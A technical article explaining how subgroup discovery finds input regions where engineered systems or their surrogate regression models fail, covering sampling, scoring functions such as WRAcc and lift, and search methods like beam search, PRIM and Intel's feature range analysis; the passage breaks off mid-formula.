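# Subgroup discovery for finding input regions where learned surrogate models fail

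## What a surrogate model is and what counts as a failure

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining method that searches a table of samples for simply described groups in which some property is unusually common or rare. In a table of patients, for example, it might find a combination of age and treatment with many complications. Engineers apply the same search to machines, circuits and simulations. Each row then records one setting of the inputs and the result, and the search looks for input ranges where bad results are concentrated. Because each result can be slow or expensive to obtain, engineers often also train a surrogate model, which predicts the result from the inputs and replaces most of the real runs. The surrogate's own errors can also be concentrated in particular input ranges.

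### The system and its samples

The system under study can be a circuit, a simulator or a vehicle controller, as long as someone can set its inputs, run it and record the response. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes an open-source program, developed at the University of Manchester and Intel, for exploring such systems. It divides a system's inputs into two kinds. Designers fix the "knobs" before the system goes into operation, and the environment sets the free inputs afterwards. For example, wire thickness on a circuit board is a knob, and the temperature around the board is a free input. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) makes the same distinction for simulations, between control variables and environmental variables. The distinction matters when a failure is found, because a designer can move a knob out of a bad range but has to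 make the system withstand a bad range of a free input.

A push-pull amplifier circuit makes a convenient small example. Its response is the voltage at the midpoint of the circuit, and it has six inputs: five resistances, which a designer chooses, and the current gain of the transistors, which varies from part to part. The Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments' *OTL Circuit Function* lists the usual ranges, among them 50 to 150 kilohms for the resistance Rb1, 25 to 70 kilohms for Rb2, and 50 to 300 for the gain. UQTestFuns' *OTL Circuit Function* gives the full formula for the voltage, so anyone can compute a "measurement" without building the circuit. If the other three resistances stay at 1, 2 and 0.5 kilohms and the gain at 100, the formula shrinks to

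V = 0.999 × 12 × Rb2 / (Rb1 + Rb2) + 1.121.

The sample table has one row per run and one column for each input and each response. The toy table in Brauße and colleagues' user manual has ten rows, two free inputs, two knobs and two responses. Intel's real tables have around 5 to 20 inputs and knobs in total.

Somebody has to decide which settings go into the table, and this choice is the design of experiments. A grid is the obvious design, but ten values for each of six inputs would take a million runs. Random settings allow any number of runs, at the price of clumps and holes. Latin hypercube sampling is a popular compromise, which Kamath (2021), in *Intelligent Sampling for Surrogate Modeling, Hyperparameter Optimization, and Data Analysis*, traces to W. J. Conover's work at Los Alamos in 1975. For N runs, it cuts the range of every input into N equal intervals and picks one value inside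 each interval. It then shuffles the N values of each input separately and reads off the rows. With all ranges rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the value of input j in run i is

(P_j(i) − U_j(i)) / N,

where P_j is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to N and U_j(i) is a random number between 0 and 1. Ten runs of the amplifier would then try ten different values of Rb1, one in each 10-kilohm interval, and also ten different values of every other input. If only one input turns out to matter, all ten runs still carry information about it.

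The guarantee holds for each input separately, not for combinations of inputs. A Latin hypercube with every sample on the diagonal is valid but leaves most of the space empty. Software therefore swaps values between samples to spread them out, although Kamath calculates that ten samples of four inputs already allow about 1.7 × 10²⁶ arrangements, too many to try them all. Even a well-spread design puts few samples in a small failure region. A region that spans a fifth of the range on each of three inputs fills 0.8% of the space, so a hundred evenly spread runs would put less than one sample in it on average.

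### The surrogate

Engineers usually train a surrogate because, as Kamath describes, a single simulation can take hours or days on a high-performance computer. They run the simulation at a limited number of settings, fit a regression model to the results and use that model as a fast interpolator. A surrogate is also called a metamodel, response surface or emulator. SMLP can train neural networks, polynomials and tree-based models as surrogates.

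For the amplifier, a very crude surrogate will do. Run the circuit at the four corners of the Rb1 and Rb2 ranges, with the other inputs as before. The voltages are 5.12 (Rb1 = 50, Rb2 = 25), 8.11 (50 and 70), 2.83 (150 and 25) and 4.93 (150 and 70). The best-fitting linear model for these four rows, by least squares, is

predicted V = 5.290 − 0.02731 × Rb1 + 0.05665 × Rb2.

The surrogate correctly predicts that the voltage falls as Rb1 increases and rises as Rb2 increases. But the true formula is curved, so the surrogate has some error nearly everywhere.

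### Three things that "failure" can mean

Suppose the specification allows at most 6 volts and the engineers tolerate a prediction error of up to 0.4 volts. The results for three new settings are as follows.

| Point | Rb1 (kΩ) | Rb2 (kΩ) | Measured voltage | Predicted voltage | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 6.06 | 5.91 | 0.15 |
| B | 85 | 55 | 5.83 | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| C | 120 | 70 | 5.54 | 5.98 | 0.44 |

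At point A, the circuit fails because its measured voltage is over the limit. The surrogate predicts an acceptable voltage there, though its error is well within tolerance. Anyone debugging the circuit wants to find points like A, so the search target is 1 for every row with a measured voltage above 6 volts and 0 for the rest. Brauße and colleagues call this task root cause analysis and treat it as the opposite of optimization, since it searches for unacceptable responses rather than excellent ones. A bad measurement does not always indicate a fault in the system, however. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) deals with tests that fail because their inputs are invalid or unrealistic.

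The surrogate predicts a failure at point B, but the real circuit works there. The target here is the predicted column, which takes almost no computation to fill for as many new settings as one likes. Arzamasov and Böhm train a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a limited number of simulation runs, use it to label a large set of new points, and search those points for regions. On average, this cut the number of simulation runs they needed by 75%. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* also replaces many test runs with a surrogate's labels, and the resulting rules about failing inputs had an average accuracy of 83% on cyber-physical and network systems. Rules with that accuracy can guide an investigation but not settle it, because some predicted failures, like B, don't occur in the real system. For the same reason,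 whenever the surrogate violates a requirement, Brauße and colleagues sample the real system around that setting. If the violation recurs there, they have found a real failure; otherwise, they add the new measurements to the training table and retrain the surrogate.

Point C passes both tests, but the surrogate is off by 0.44 volts there, more than the engineers tolerate. For somebody who wants to improve the surrogate, or to know where not to trust it, the last column is the one to search. *SubROC* (2025), for example, targets the quality of a model's predictions, using subgroup search to find groups on which a classifier performs exceptionally. Filling the last column takes as much work as filling the first, because every row needs both a measurement and a prediction. The search also needs rows that the surrogate did not train on. The amplifier surrogate is off by only 0.22 volts at each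 of the four training corners, half its error at C, so a search through the training rows alone would miss the larger error.

A row can be a failure in more than one sense. When Rb1 is 50 and Rb2 is 70, the measured voltage is 8.11 and the predicted voltage is 7.89, which is a failure in the first two senses but not the third.

### From failing points to regions

A list of failing rows is a poor explanation. Brauße and colleagues point out that counterexamples to a requirement are separate points in the input space, and that it is unclear which of their values are critical. Point A has six input values, including a gain of 100 and an Rb1 of 50 kilohms. Moving the gain across its whole range, from 50 to 300, changes the voltage at A by less than 0.01 volts, but nothing in the full table shows that the gain is less important than Rb1. A hundred more failing rows would each include a gain too,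 and the reader would still have to work out that it makes no difference.

A region can leave features out. For example, "Rb1 at most 80 and Rb2 at least 55" constrains only two of the amplifier's six inputs. With the other four as before, every setting inside this region exceeds 6 volts. The region also shows that the two resistances act together, since a low Rb1 alone is harmless (5.12 volts at the corner with Rb2 = 25), and so is a high Rb2 (4.93 volts at the corner with Rb1 = 150).

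The formal definition follows the same pattern. In the terms of Atzmueller (2015), in *Subgroup Discovery*, a selector is a single test that is true or false for each row, such as whether a numeric feature lies in a given interval. A description is a conjunction of selectors, which means that all of them must be true at once. For numeric features the region therefore consists of all inputs x with

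a_j ≤ x_j ≤ b_j for every feature j in J,

where J is a small set of features, usually one to three, and every feature outside J may take any value. A one-sided condition like "at most 80" is an interval that runs to the end of the feature's range. The subgroup is the set of samples that fall inside the region, together with the description. With no conditions at all, the subgroup is the whole table.

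Regions of this kind are boxes, which seldom match the shape of the failure region. In the amplifier, the true boundary is a slanted line, because the voltage passes 6 volts roughly where Rb2 exceeds 0.69 times Rb1. The box above contains only failures, but it covers only about half of the failing combinations of the two resistances and leaves out point A. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, treat the problem more generally by allowing a subgroup to be any part of the feature space. They prove that, if the space divides into finitely many uniform pieces, the most unusual subgroup of a required minimum size is a union of such pieces, with at most one included only in part. A single conjunction will in general miss this subgroup, but most methods accept that loss to get a description that an engineer can read and dispute. *Reflections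 on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which covers driver-assistance systems among others, describes earlier work that extracted the input conditions leading to failures and then checked them against domain knowledge. Such conditions help engineers locate and repair faults.

### Where subgroup discovery comes from

The usual starting point is Explora, a program that Klösgen (1996) presented as a "discovery assistant" in *EXPLORA*. An analyst picked a property of interest, and Explora built subgroups from the other variables and compared the share or average of that property in each subgroup with its value in the whole population. *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms* (Klösgen, 1999) gives Explora's results for one factory, where 20% of the productions in 1995 were good. The share was 66% among productions that met two particular conditions, and 94% among those that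 also met two further conditions. A search for bad productions would have worked the same way with the target reversed. Explora ran on a Macintosh, and a search through 100,000 candidates took about ten hours.

Stefan Wrobel's *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* (1997) defined the task compactly the following year. The user supplies the data, a language for describing groups, a quality function that rates how interesting a group is, and a number k; the task is to find the k best groups. Wrobel wanted to find, for example, that patients once treated in a small hospital were significantly more likely to suffer complications. A database would normally store patients and treatments in separate tables, and Wrobel's algorithm, MIDOS, extended the search from Explora's single table to several linked ones. The quality function had to combine how unusual a group is with how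 large it is, and later work has kept that requirement.

Neither program was a classifier. A classifier has to give an answer for every possible input, and a decision tree does so by dividing the whole input space into pieces and assigning a class to each. Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009), in *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, show the difference on a survey in which 14 people approved or disapproved of an issue. The decision tree split them by marital status, then split the single people by sex and the divorced people by whether they had children, so that each person fell into exactly one leaf. A search for individual rules instead reported, among others, that men disapprove. This rule is a weak predictor, since it holds for 4 of the 7 men, but it is a useful description because those 4 men are all but one of the people who disapproved, and no single leaf of the tree groups them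 together. The search also reported the narrower rule that single men disapprove, which held for all three of them, and left the reader to decide which of the two overlapping groups was more helpful. It dropped the tree's rule about divorced people without children because three people were too few to pass its statistical test, whereas the tree needed that leaf because it had to assign everyone a class.

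This freedom is the main appeal of subgroup discovery for finding failures. If 95% of the samples pass, a classifier can be 95% accurate by predicting a pass everywhere, without finding any failures. A subgroup search can ignore the passing majority, except as a standard of comparison, and return one small box. The two approaches differ more in their goals than in their methods, and a tree can serve as the first step of a subgroup search. Yang and colleagues grow a tree, then keep only the leaves that together deviate most from the whole table. On 19 benchmark datasets, their method had the best average rank across a wide range of minimum subgroup sizes.

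## How a region is scored

A subgroup search uses its quality function to rank thousands of candidate boxes. Most quality functions for pass/fail data use just four counts: the samples in the table (N), the failures among them (F), the samples inside the region (n) and the failures inside the region (f). The formulas are the same whether "failure" means a bad measurement, a bad prediction or a large model error. In this section's examples, whether a sample fails depends on the system's measured response.

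### Precision, coverage, lift and WRAcc

The base rate, p0 = F / N, is the share of failures in the whole table, and it serves as the standard of comparison. The basic measures of a region are:

- coverage = n
- precision: p = f / n
- lift = p / p0
- weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) = (n / N) × (p − p0)

Suppose a table has 1,000 samples and 120 failures, so the base rate is 0.12. The search has to rank three regions that do not overlap. (They have no connection with points A, B and C in the amplifier example.)

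| Region | Samples | Failures | Precision | Lift | WRAcc | Square-root version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 5.8 | 0.035 | 0.142 |
| B | 200 | 66 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 8.3 | 0.007 | 0.079 |

In the last three columns, region C ranks first by lift, B by WRAcc, and A by the square-root version, (n / N)^0.5 × (p − p0).

Multiplying WRAcc by N gives a region's surplus of failures over the base rate, which is easier to understand. Region B has 200 samples, which would include 24 failures at the base rate. It has 66, a surplus of 42. The surplus is 34.8 in region A and only 7 in region C, which has too few samples for a large surplus.

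Lift ignores a region's size. Its maximum is 1 / p0, which every region without a passing sample reaches, even one with a single failure. This limit matters most when failures are common. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (Khasidashvili, 2022) reports a set of Intel processor tests in which 2,626 of 2,826 runs failed, so lift could not exceed 1.0762. Two regions in the results, one with 2,619 failures and the other with 106, contained no passing runs, so both had a lift of 1.0762.

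WRAcc also has a maximum, p0 × (1 − p0), which a region reaches if it contains every failure and nothing else. The maximum is 0.106 in the example and 0.066 for the Intel tests. Khasidashvili's table of results shows 0.5328 for the nearly perfect Intel region with 2,619 failures, which matches a rescaled value, (1 + WRAcc) / 2. *Subgroup Discovery with Small and Alternative Feature Sets* (Bach, 2025) divides WRAcc by its maximum to compare scores between tables with different base rates. The result equals the share of all failures in the region minus the share of all passing samples in it. This is 55% − 15%, or about 0.40, for region B and 0.997 for the large Intel region.

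An engineer's choice between regions A, B and C depends on the task. Region C is a good place to start looking for a cause, because all eight of its samples failed, but fixing that cause would remove only 8 of the 120 failures. Region B contains more than half of all failures, so it is a sensible place to concentrate testing or monitoring. It is a weak explanation, though, because two thirds of its samples pass and something outside its description must determine which ones fail. If the engineer can control the features and wants to forbid some settings, region A looks like a good choice. Forbidding it would remove 42 failures and 18 good samples. Forbidding B instead would remove 24 more failures, but also 116 more good samples.

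### How much size should count

Lift, WRAcc and the square-root version differ mainly in how much they reward size. They belong to, or rank regions in the same order as, a family that goes back to Klösgen:

quality = (n / N)^a × (p − p0), with a between 0 and 1.

*Targets and Quality Functions*, the documentation of the open-source Python package pysubgroup, uses this form. Setting a = 0 removes size from the formula and gives the same ranking as lift, while setting a = 1 gives WRAcc.

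The square root, a = 0.5, has a statistical motive. If a region were just a random handful of n samples, its precision would vary around the base rate with a standard error of √(p0(1 − p0) / n). Dividing the observed difference by this standard error gives

z = (p − p0) × √n / √(p0(1 − p0)),

and because p0 is the same for every region, z ranks regions exactly as a = 0.5 does. The values are 13.8 for A, 9.1 for B and 7.7 for C. Atzmueller accordingly calls this version a simplified binomial function. The values are not ordinary significance levels, however, because the search has picked the best of many candidates, a problem for a later section.

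The exponent a can take other values too. In the example, C wins for any a below about 0.21, A wins from there to about 0.84, and B wins above that. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) tuned the exponent for rule learners, which combine many rules into a classifier, and arrived at 0.4323. In *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, they suggest that precision should count for more than coverage in that setting because later rules can pick up the cases that earlier rules missed. This reason applies to debugging only if the engineers intend to search repeatedly rather than look at just the top region.

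An engineer may find it easier to name a minimum size than an exponent. Yang and colleagues argue that the user should ask for the most deviating subgroup with at least a given number of samples, instead of fixing one trade-off between size and deviation. With precision as the measure of deviation, C is the best of the three regions for any minimum up to 8, A for a minimum of 9 to 60, and B for 61 to 200. In their experiments on numeric responses, methods with a built-in trade-off often returned no valid subgroup when the minimum was large. With a minimum of 150 samples, one of the four competing methods returned none on most of the 19 datasets, and another returned none on about half. Yang and colleagues did not retune these methods for each minimum. Retuning might have narrowed the gap, but a user would have to know each method's internals to do it.

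### Precision first, coverage second

Khasidashvili's debugging method uses a stricter rule, ranking regions by precision and using coverage only to break ties. If regions still tie, the one with fewer conditions can rank first. Precision comes first because a region with a precision of 1 offers a clear explanation for the failures inside it, although that explanation may be wrong. Among such regions, a larger one is better because a single fix might resolve more failures.

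Khasidashvili gives a small example in which WRAcc ranks regions differently from this ordering. Of 80 samples, 20 are failures. The first region contains 10 failures and no passing samples, and the second contains 13 failures and 7 passing samples.

- First region: precision 1, WRAcc = (10 / 80) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.09375
- Second region: precision 0.65, WRAcc = (20 / 80) × (0.65 − 0.25) = 0.1

WRAcc ranks the second region higher, with a surplus of 8 failures against 7.5 for the first. For that small gain, an engineer would have to accept seven passing samples that contradict the explanation. The precision-first order seems clearly better here for finding a cause.

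Ranking by precision first can also give very poor results, because coverage only breaks ties and can't make up for even a slight loss of precision. A region whose only sample is a failure would rank above a region with 999 failures and one passing sample, even if the passing result was a recording error. Khasidashvili's program reduces this risk by also selecting regions by WRAcc and lift. An engineer then chooses among the candidates, and the search can run again on the failures that remain unexplained. Anyone using the precision-first order alone would at least want to set a minimum coverage.

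### Numeric responses

So far every sample has either passed or failed. A voltage or a prediction error is a number, and the family of scores extends to numbers by putting averages in place of shares:

quality = (n / N)^a × (m − m0),

where m is the mean response inside the region and m0 is the mean of the whole table. If the response is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the means are the shares and the earlier formula comes back. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes the version with a = 1 as the most common choice for a single numeric target.

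The mean shift misses some differences between regions. Suppose a table has 100 voltage readings with a mean of 5.0 volts. Regions D and E contain ten readings each, and the other 80 readings are all below 5.5 volts.

| | Region D | Region E |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | five at 6.1 V, five at 6.3 V | five at 5.8 V, five at 7.6 V |
| Mean | 6.2 V | 6.7 V |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 V | 0.9 V |
| Mean shift, a = 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
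| t-type score | 37.9 | 6.0 |
| WRAcc, failure above 5.7 V | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| WRAcc, failure above 6.0 V | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| WRAcc, failure above 7.0 V | −0.005 | 0.045 |

By mean shift, E wins. But no reading in E is anywhere near its mean of 6.7 volts, whereas every reading in D is within 0.1 volts of 6.2. A t-type score takes this into account by dividing the shift by the standard deviation s inside the region:

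t = √n × (m − m0) / s.

This score puts D far ahead. *Fast Exhaustive Subgroup Discovery with Numerical Target Concepts* (Lemmerich, Atzmueller and Puppe, 2015), in its survey of numeric scores, warns against a direct statistical interpretation of this score when the response is not normally distributed and the region has fewer than about 30 samples. Both conditions apply to D and E, so 37.9 can be used for ranking at most. The formula also gives high scores to regions whose readings happen to be nearly identical, because a very small s makes t very large.

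Boley, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery*, measured how much the neglect of spread matters in practice. They ran searches on 25 datasets with a score that multiplied coverage by the shift in the median. On average, the responses inside the winning region were more scattered than in the whole table, with 113% of its spread. So a statement like "these samples have a high response" would often have been false for many members of the group. Their remedy replaces the region's share of the samples with a corrected coverage,

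(n / N) × max(1 − d / d0, 0),

where d is the mean absolute distance from the median inside the region and d0 is the same quantity for the whole table. The spread fell to 49%, and the winning regions became smaller, with 30% of the samples on average instead of 44%.

If d0 were 0.8 volts in the example, D would keep seven eighths of its coverage and E would lose all of it, because E's d, 0.9 volts, exceeds d0. That penalty is harsh, since E contains the five worst readings in the table. An engineer would probably want to see E, because its scatter could mean that its description lacks a condition that would separate the readings of 7.6 volts from those of 5.8.

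Other scores address other weaknesses of the mean. A single false reading of 60 volts, perhaps from a loose probe, would raise the mean of D by more than 5 volts but hardly change its median. Lemmerich and colleagues list scores based on medians and ranks, which are less sensitive to outliers. If a response can be too high or too low, scoring by the absolute value of the mean shift finds both kinds of region in one search. It can still miss a region where half the readings are too high and half too low, because the mean there may be normal. A score that compares standard deviations would find such a region.

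A score can also compare the whole distribution of responses. Yang and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It detects differences that a mean or median would hide, but it takes more data to estimate, and multiplying it by the region's size does not make an unreliable estimate reliable. In their simulation, one region truly differed from the background and another, nearly twice as large, did not. With 30 samples in the region that differed, the divergence multiplied by size still ranked the larger region higher in more than 20% of trials.

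### Choosing a failure threshold

The alternative is to apply a threshold to the response, which turns it back into passes and failures. *Feature range analysis* (Khasidashvili and Norman, 2021) describes an algorithm from Intel that can use either the thresholded response or the original numeric one.

The cut discards how far each value is above or below the limit. With a limit of 6.0 volts, readings of 3 and 5.8 count the same, as do readings of 6.1 and 7.6. Lemmerich and colleagues give the example of a search for groups of older people that counts only those over 70. It would miss a group with many members between 60 and 70, and it could not distinguish a group of mostly 60-year-olds from one of mostly 20-year-olds.

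The last three rows of the table show how this can change a ranking even when the measurements stay the same. If failure starts at 5.7 volts, D and E tie, because all their readings fail. At 6.0 volts, D ranks first by a wide margin. At 7.0 volts, E ranks first, while D contains no failures and scores below zero.

When the specification sets a hard limit, the score can use it directly. A part that must stay below 6 volts fails at 6.1, and the engineers want to know where that happens. Often, though, the limit is a matter of judgment. The tolerance for the amplifier surrogate's error was 0.4 volts, for example, but 0.3 or 0.5 would have been just as defensible. In such cases the search is worth repeating with several limits, because if a region ranks first at only one of them, its rank depends heavily on the choice of limit.

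### Unequal costs

A failure may matter much more than a false alarm, or much less. Gamberger and Lavrač (2011), in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, discuss a score that states the exchange rate openly:

quality = f − c × (n − f).

Here n − f is the number of passing samples inside the region, and c is the number of failures needed to offset each one. Region B scores highest if c is below 0.21, A if c is between 0.21 and 1.89, and C if c is above 1.89. In *ROC 'n' Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz and Flach treat scores of this kind, which are used to find the best point under known or assumed costs, as one of two basic types.

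WRAcc is a score of this type in which the base rate sets the penalty for each passing sample. It ranks regions the same way as a score with c = p0 / (1 − p0), which is 0.14 in the example. One extra failure therefore offsets about seven passing samples, regardless of how much a false alarm matters in practice. The penalty falls as failures become rarer, so WRAcc tends towards large, diluted regions when failures are rare. For the Intel tests, where 93% of runs failed, the penalty is about 13 failures per passing run.

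Gamberger and Lavrač's algorithm instead uses the ratio f / (n − f + g), where a larger g tolerates more passing samples. C scores highest when g is below about 4.2, A when it is between that value and 185, and B when it is above 185. They prefer the ratio because it retains more promising partial descriptions during a step-by-step search.

Some failures are also more serious than others. *Cost-based quality measures in subgroup discovery* deals with data in which every example has both a label and a cost. One simple way to include these costs is to use them as a numeric response, with 0 for a pass. Suppose the eight failures in region C each destroy a part, at a cost of 10, and every other failure forces a restart, at a cost of 1. The mean cost in the table is then 0.192, and the mean-shift score with a = 1 is 0.078 for C, 0.030 for A and 0.028 for B. Region C now ranks first even though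 it is the smallest region and this formula gives the most weight to size.

C has 8 failures and no passing samples, A has 42 and 18, and B has 66 and 134. Each larger region has more failures but also more passing samples, so none is better than another on both counts. The right ranking therefore cannot be determined from the data alone, because whether the extra failures are worth the extra passing samples depends on what the engineers plan to do with the region. Lemmerich and colleagues catalogue more than a dozen numeric scores but leave the question of when to use which to future work.

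People also care about things that none of these formulas measure. Gamberger and Lavrač worked with a medical expert looking for groups at high risk of heart disease. The expert wanted groups with at least 20% of the patients and preferably under 10% of the healthy people, a standard that only region A would meet here. The expert also required the connection between a group's conditions to make medical sense. None of the five groups the expert chose was optimal for any setting of the score, though all five were close to optimal.

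## How the search finds candidate regions

A computer can score one region almost instantly, but the number of possible regions is huge. Suppose a table has 10 features and an engineer cuts the range of each into 10 bins. An interval of neighbouring bins can start and end at any bin, which gives 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 intervals, or 54 without the full range, since the full range is no condition at all. There are 120 ways to pick three features out of ten, so the number of boxes with conditions on exactly three features is

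120 × 54³ = 18,895,680.

Boxes on two features add 131,220, and boxes on one feature add 540. Scoring them all takes 19 seconds at a million boxes a second. With 20 bins per feature, there are 1.1 billion three-feature boxes alone, and scoring those takes 18 minutes. If each feature has 1,000 distinct values and every one can serve as a cut point, the count rises to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, and scoring them would take the same computer nearly half a million years.

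Search methods therefore restrict the cut points, skip most of the boxes, or do both. In this section's examples, "failure" again means a bad measured response from the system.

### Where to cut

The simplest bins have equal widths or equal numbers of samples, regardless of where the failures are. Suppose 1,000 samples are spread evenly over temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees, and the only failures are the 120 samples between 74 and 86 degrees. With bins 10 degrees wide, the search cannot find that interval.

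| Interval | Samples | Failures | Precision | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bin, 70–80 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Two bins, 70–90 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| True boundary, 74–86 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.106 |

Widening the range from 74–86 to 70–90 lowers WRAcc only slightly, but it also lowers precision to 0.60, which could lead an engineer to conclude, wrongly in this example, that a second factor decides which hot samples fail.

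Narrower bins reduce the error but increase the number of boxes. Instead of using bins, the search can allow a cut at every value in the table. Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, points out that no other cut points are necessary, because moving a bound between two neighbouring values doesn't change which samples are inside. But such fine cuts can follow chance features of the sample, for instance by ending a box just before a lone passing test.

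### Beam search

Beam search keeps a short list of promising boxes, the beam, and tries to improve them. Bach describes a version adapted from pysubgroup:

1. Fill the list with w copies of the whole input space.
2. For each box that changed in the last round, try every value of every feature inside the box as a new lower bound, and then as a new upper bound.
3. If a new box scores higher than the worst box on the list and is not on it already, replace the worst box.
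4. Stop when a round changes nothing, and return the best box.

With 10 features and 1,000 distinct values each, the search computes at most 20,000 scores per box in each round, or at most 200,000 for a list of ten boxes.

For WRAcc there is a shortcut, because the score is a sum over samples:

N × WRAcc = f × (1 − p0) − (n − f) × p0.

Every failure inside the box adds 1 − p0 to the box's score, and every passing sample subtracts p0, where p0 is the base failure rate. Suppose eight samples, sorted by temperature, have the results pass, pass, fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass. The base rate is 0.375, so each failure adds 0.625 and each pass subtracts 0.375. The interval from the third sample to the sixth scores 1.5. Stopping after the fourth sample would score only 1.25, so the better interval includes the pass in the middle. A program can find the best interval in one scan through the sorted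 values, because it only has to store the best starting point so far as it tries each end point. The Best Interval method uses this scan to set both bounds of a feature at once, whereas ordinary beam search changes one bound at a time.

Beam search has trouble with two features that matter only jointly. Suppose a part fails when temperature and voltage are both in the upper half of their ranges, or both in the lower half. Half of all samples then fail, as do half of the hot, cold, high-voltage and low-voltage samples. Apart from chance differences, every box with a single condition therefore has a WRAcc of 0. The box "both in the upper half" has a precision of 1 and a WRAcc of 0.125, but beam search can reach it only through a box with one of the two conditions. If the table has eight other, irrelevant features, whether such a box gets onto the list depends on chance. A longer list makes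 this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Most joint effects are easier to find. If a part fails only when temperature and voltage are both in their top fifth, the base rate is 4%, but 20% of the hot samples fail. The temperature condition alone has a lift of 5, so beam search will find it. The search misses a joint effect only when one feature's effects cancel out across the values of the other. An engineer who suspects this can score all 131,220 two-feature boxes.

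### Exhaustive search with a bound

An exhaustive search can skip a box without scoring it if no box of that kind could win. Tightening a box can only remove samples. The best possible result of tightening is therefore a smaller box that keeps all f failures and loses every passing sample. Its WRAcc would be

f × (1 − p0) / N,

so this is an upper bound for every box inside the current one.

In the earlier table of 1,000 samples and 120 failures, region B has 66 failures among 200 samples, which gives it a WRAcc of 0.042. Suppose B is the best box so far when the search reaches region A, which has 42 failures. The bound for A is 42 × 0.88 / 1,000 = 0.037, so no box inside A can beat B, and the search skips them all. The bound for B is 0.058, so the boxes inside B are still worth examining. As long as B is the best box, the search can skip the boxes inside any box with fewer than 48 failures.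 If the user wants the best ten boxes, the search compares each bound with the WRAcc of the tenth-best box so far.

How much of the search the bound rules out depends on the quality function. With precision alone, the bound cannot rule out any box that contains a failure, because a smaller box inside it might contain only failures. A minimum coverage tightens the bound. For example, if a region must have at least 20 samples, a box with 15 failures cannot contain a region with a precision above 0.75.

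Two programs of this type are SD-Map, which builds on an algorithm for finding frequent patterns, and BSD, which stores the data as bit strings to speed up counting. Both need bins, so their search is exhaustive only over those bins. In Bach's experiments, each description could also use only one bin per feature, as in the first row of the temperature table. The worst case is still slow despite the pruning. Without a limit on the number of features, the two programs failed to finish within two days on five of 27 datasets.

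### Peeling a box with PRIM

Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher's Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), from 1999, also starts with the whole input space, but it removes only a thin strip at a time. The candidate strips are the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the remaining values of each feature. PRIM removes the strip that leaves the best-scoring box, and repeats this until the box reaches a minimum size. It then returns the best box it found along the way. Bach leaves out the original method's "pasting" phase, which widens the box again, because it may have little effect.

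After t rounds, the box contains 0.95ᵗ of the samples, so shrinking it to 12% takes 42 rounds. With ten features, PRIM compares 20 strips in each round, so it scores about 840 boxes in total, a tiny fraction of the 18.9 million. The thin strips make the method "patient". A search that halved the box each time would reach 12.5% in three cuts, and one bad cut could ruin the result, whereas one bad strip out of 42 does much less damage.

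The fixed thickness also limits PRIM's accuracy. Suppose a box contains 200 samples, and the only passing ones are the four hottest. The next strip contains ten samples, so removing the four passes also removes six failures. Thinner strips would fit better, but PRIM would then need more rounds and would base each choice on fewer samples.

PRIM has one advantage over beam search in finding the joint effect of temperature and voltage. It removes the best available strip even when no strip improves the score. If the first few strips happen to remove low temperatures, most of the remaining samples are hot. Among those, low-voltage samples mostly pass, so PRIM starts to remove low voltages too. But the first strips still depend on luck, and PRIM may waste many of them on the eight irrelevant features.

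### Feature range analysis

Khasidashvili and Norman's algorithm at Intel reduces the number of boxes by selecting the best candidates at every stage.

The algorithm first ranks the original features by how closely they relate to the response and keeps the top few. It then adds features that are relevant to the response but overlap little with one another, a criterion known as maximum relevance and minimum redundancy. Without this second step, the selected features might all be near-copies of one another, such as five versions of the same temperature reading.

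Next, the algorithm creates ranges of values for each selected feature. The ranges can overlap and vary in length, down to a single value, so 70–80, 74–86 and 70–90 degrees can all be candidates at once. This largely solves the problem of fixed bins. Each range becomes a yes/no feature that is 1 for the samples inside it. The algorithm applies its two selections to these new features and also keeps the ranges that score best under each quality function, such as WRAcc or lift.

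The search then combines the surviving ranges into pairs, always on two different features, and selects again. It forms triplets by combining each surviving pair with a surviving single range. If 40 candidates survive each stage, it scores at most 780 pairs and 1,600 triplets.

A pair of ranges can isolate failures much better than either range alone. In one of Khasidashvili's examples, one range contains 3 passing tests and the other contains 106, but no passing test falls in both, so the pair contains only failures, 67 in total. The range with 106 passing tests is a poor region by itself, so a user who keeps too few candidates in the earlier selection would drop it, and the search could not form the pair.

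Features that matter only jointly are harder to find because the algorithm builds pairs from single ranges that have already passed a selection. In the temperature and voltage example, neither feature alone has any visible relation to the response, so its ranges may be dropped before they can be paired. Overlapping ranges do not help. As with beam search, the remedy is to keep more candidates or score all pairs directly.

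Range features can also serve as inputs to a predictive model. According to *Feature range analysis*, they can improve prediction accuracy on most of the datasets tested, so the same search could help build a better surrogate.

### Leaving the search to a solver

A general-purpose solver can find the best box if someone writes the task as a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Bach did this for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which accept a mixture of the two. The unknowns are a lower bound l_j and an upper bound u_j for each feature, and a yes/no variable b_i for each sample, with

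b_i = 1 exactly when l_j ≤ x_ij ≤ u_j for every feature j.

The solver has to maximize WRAcc, which in these terms is

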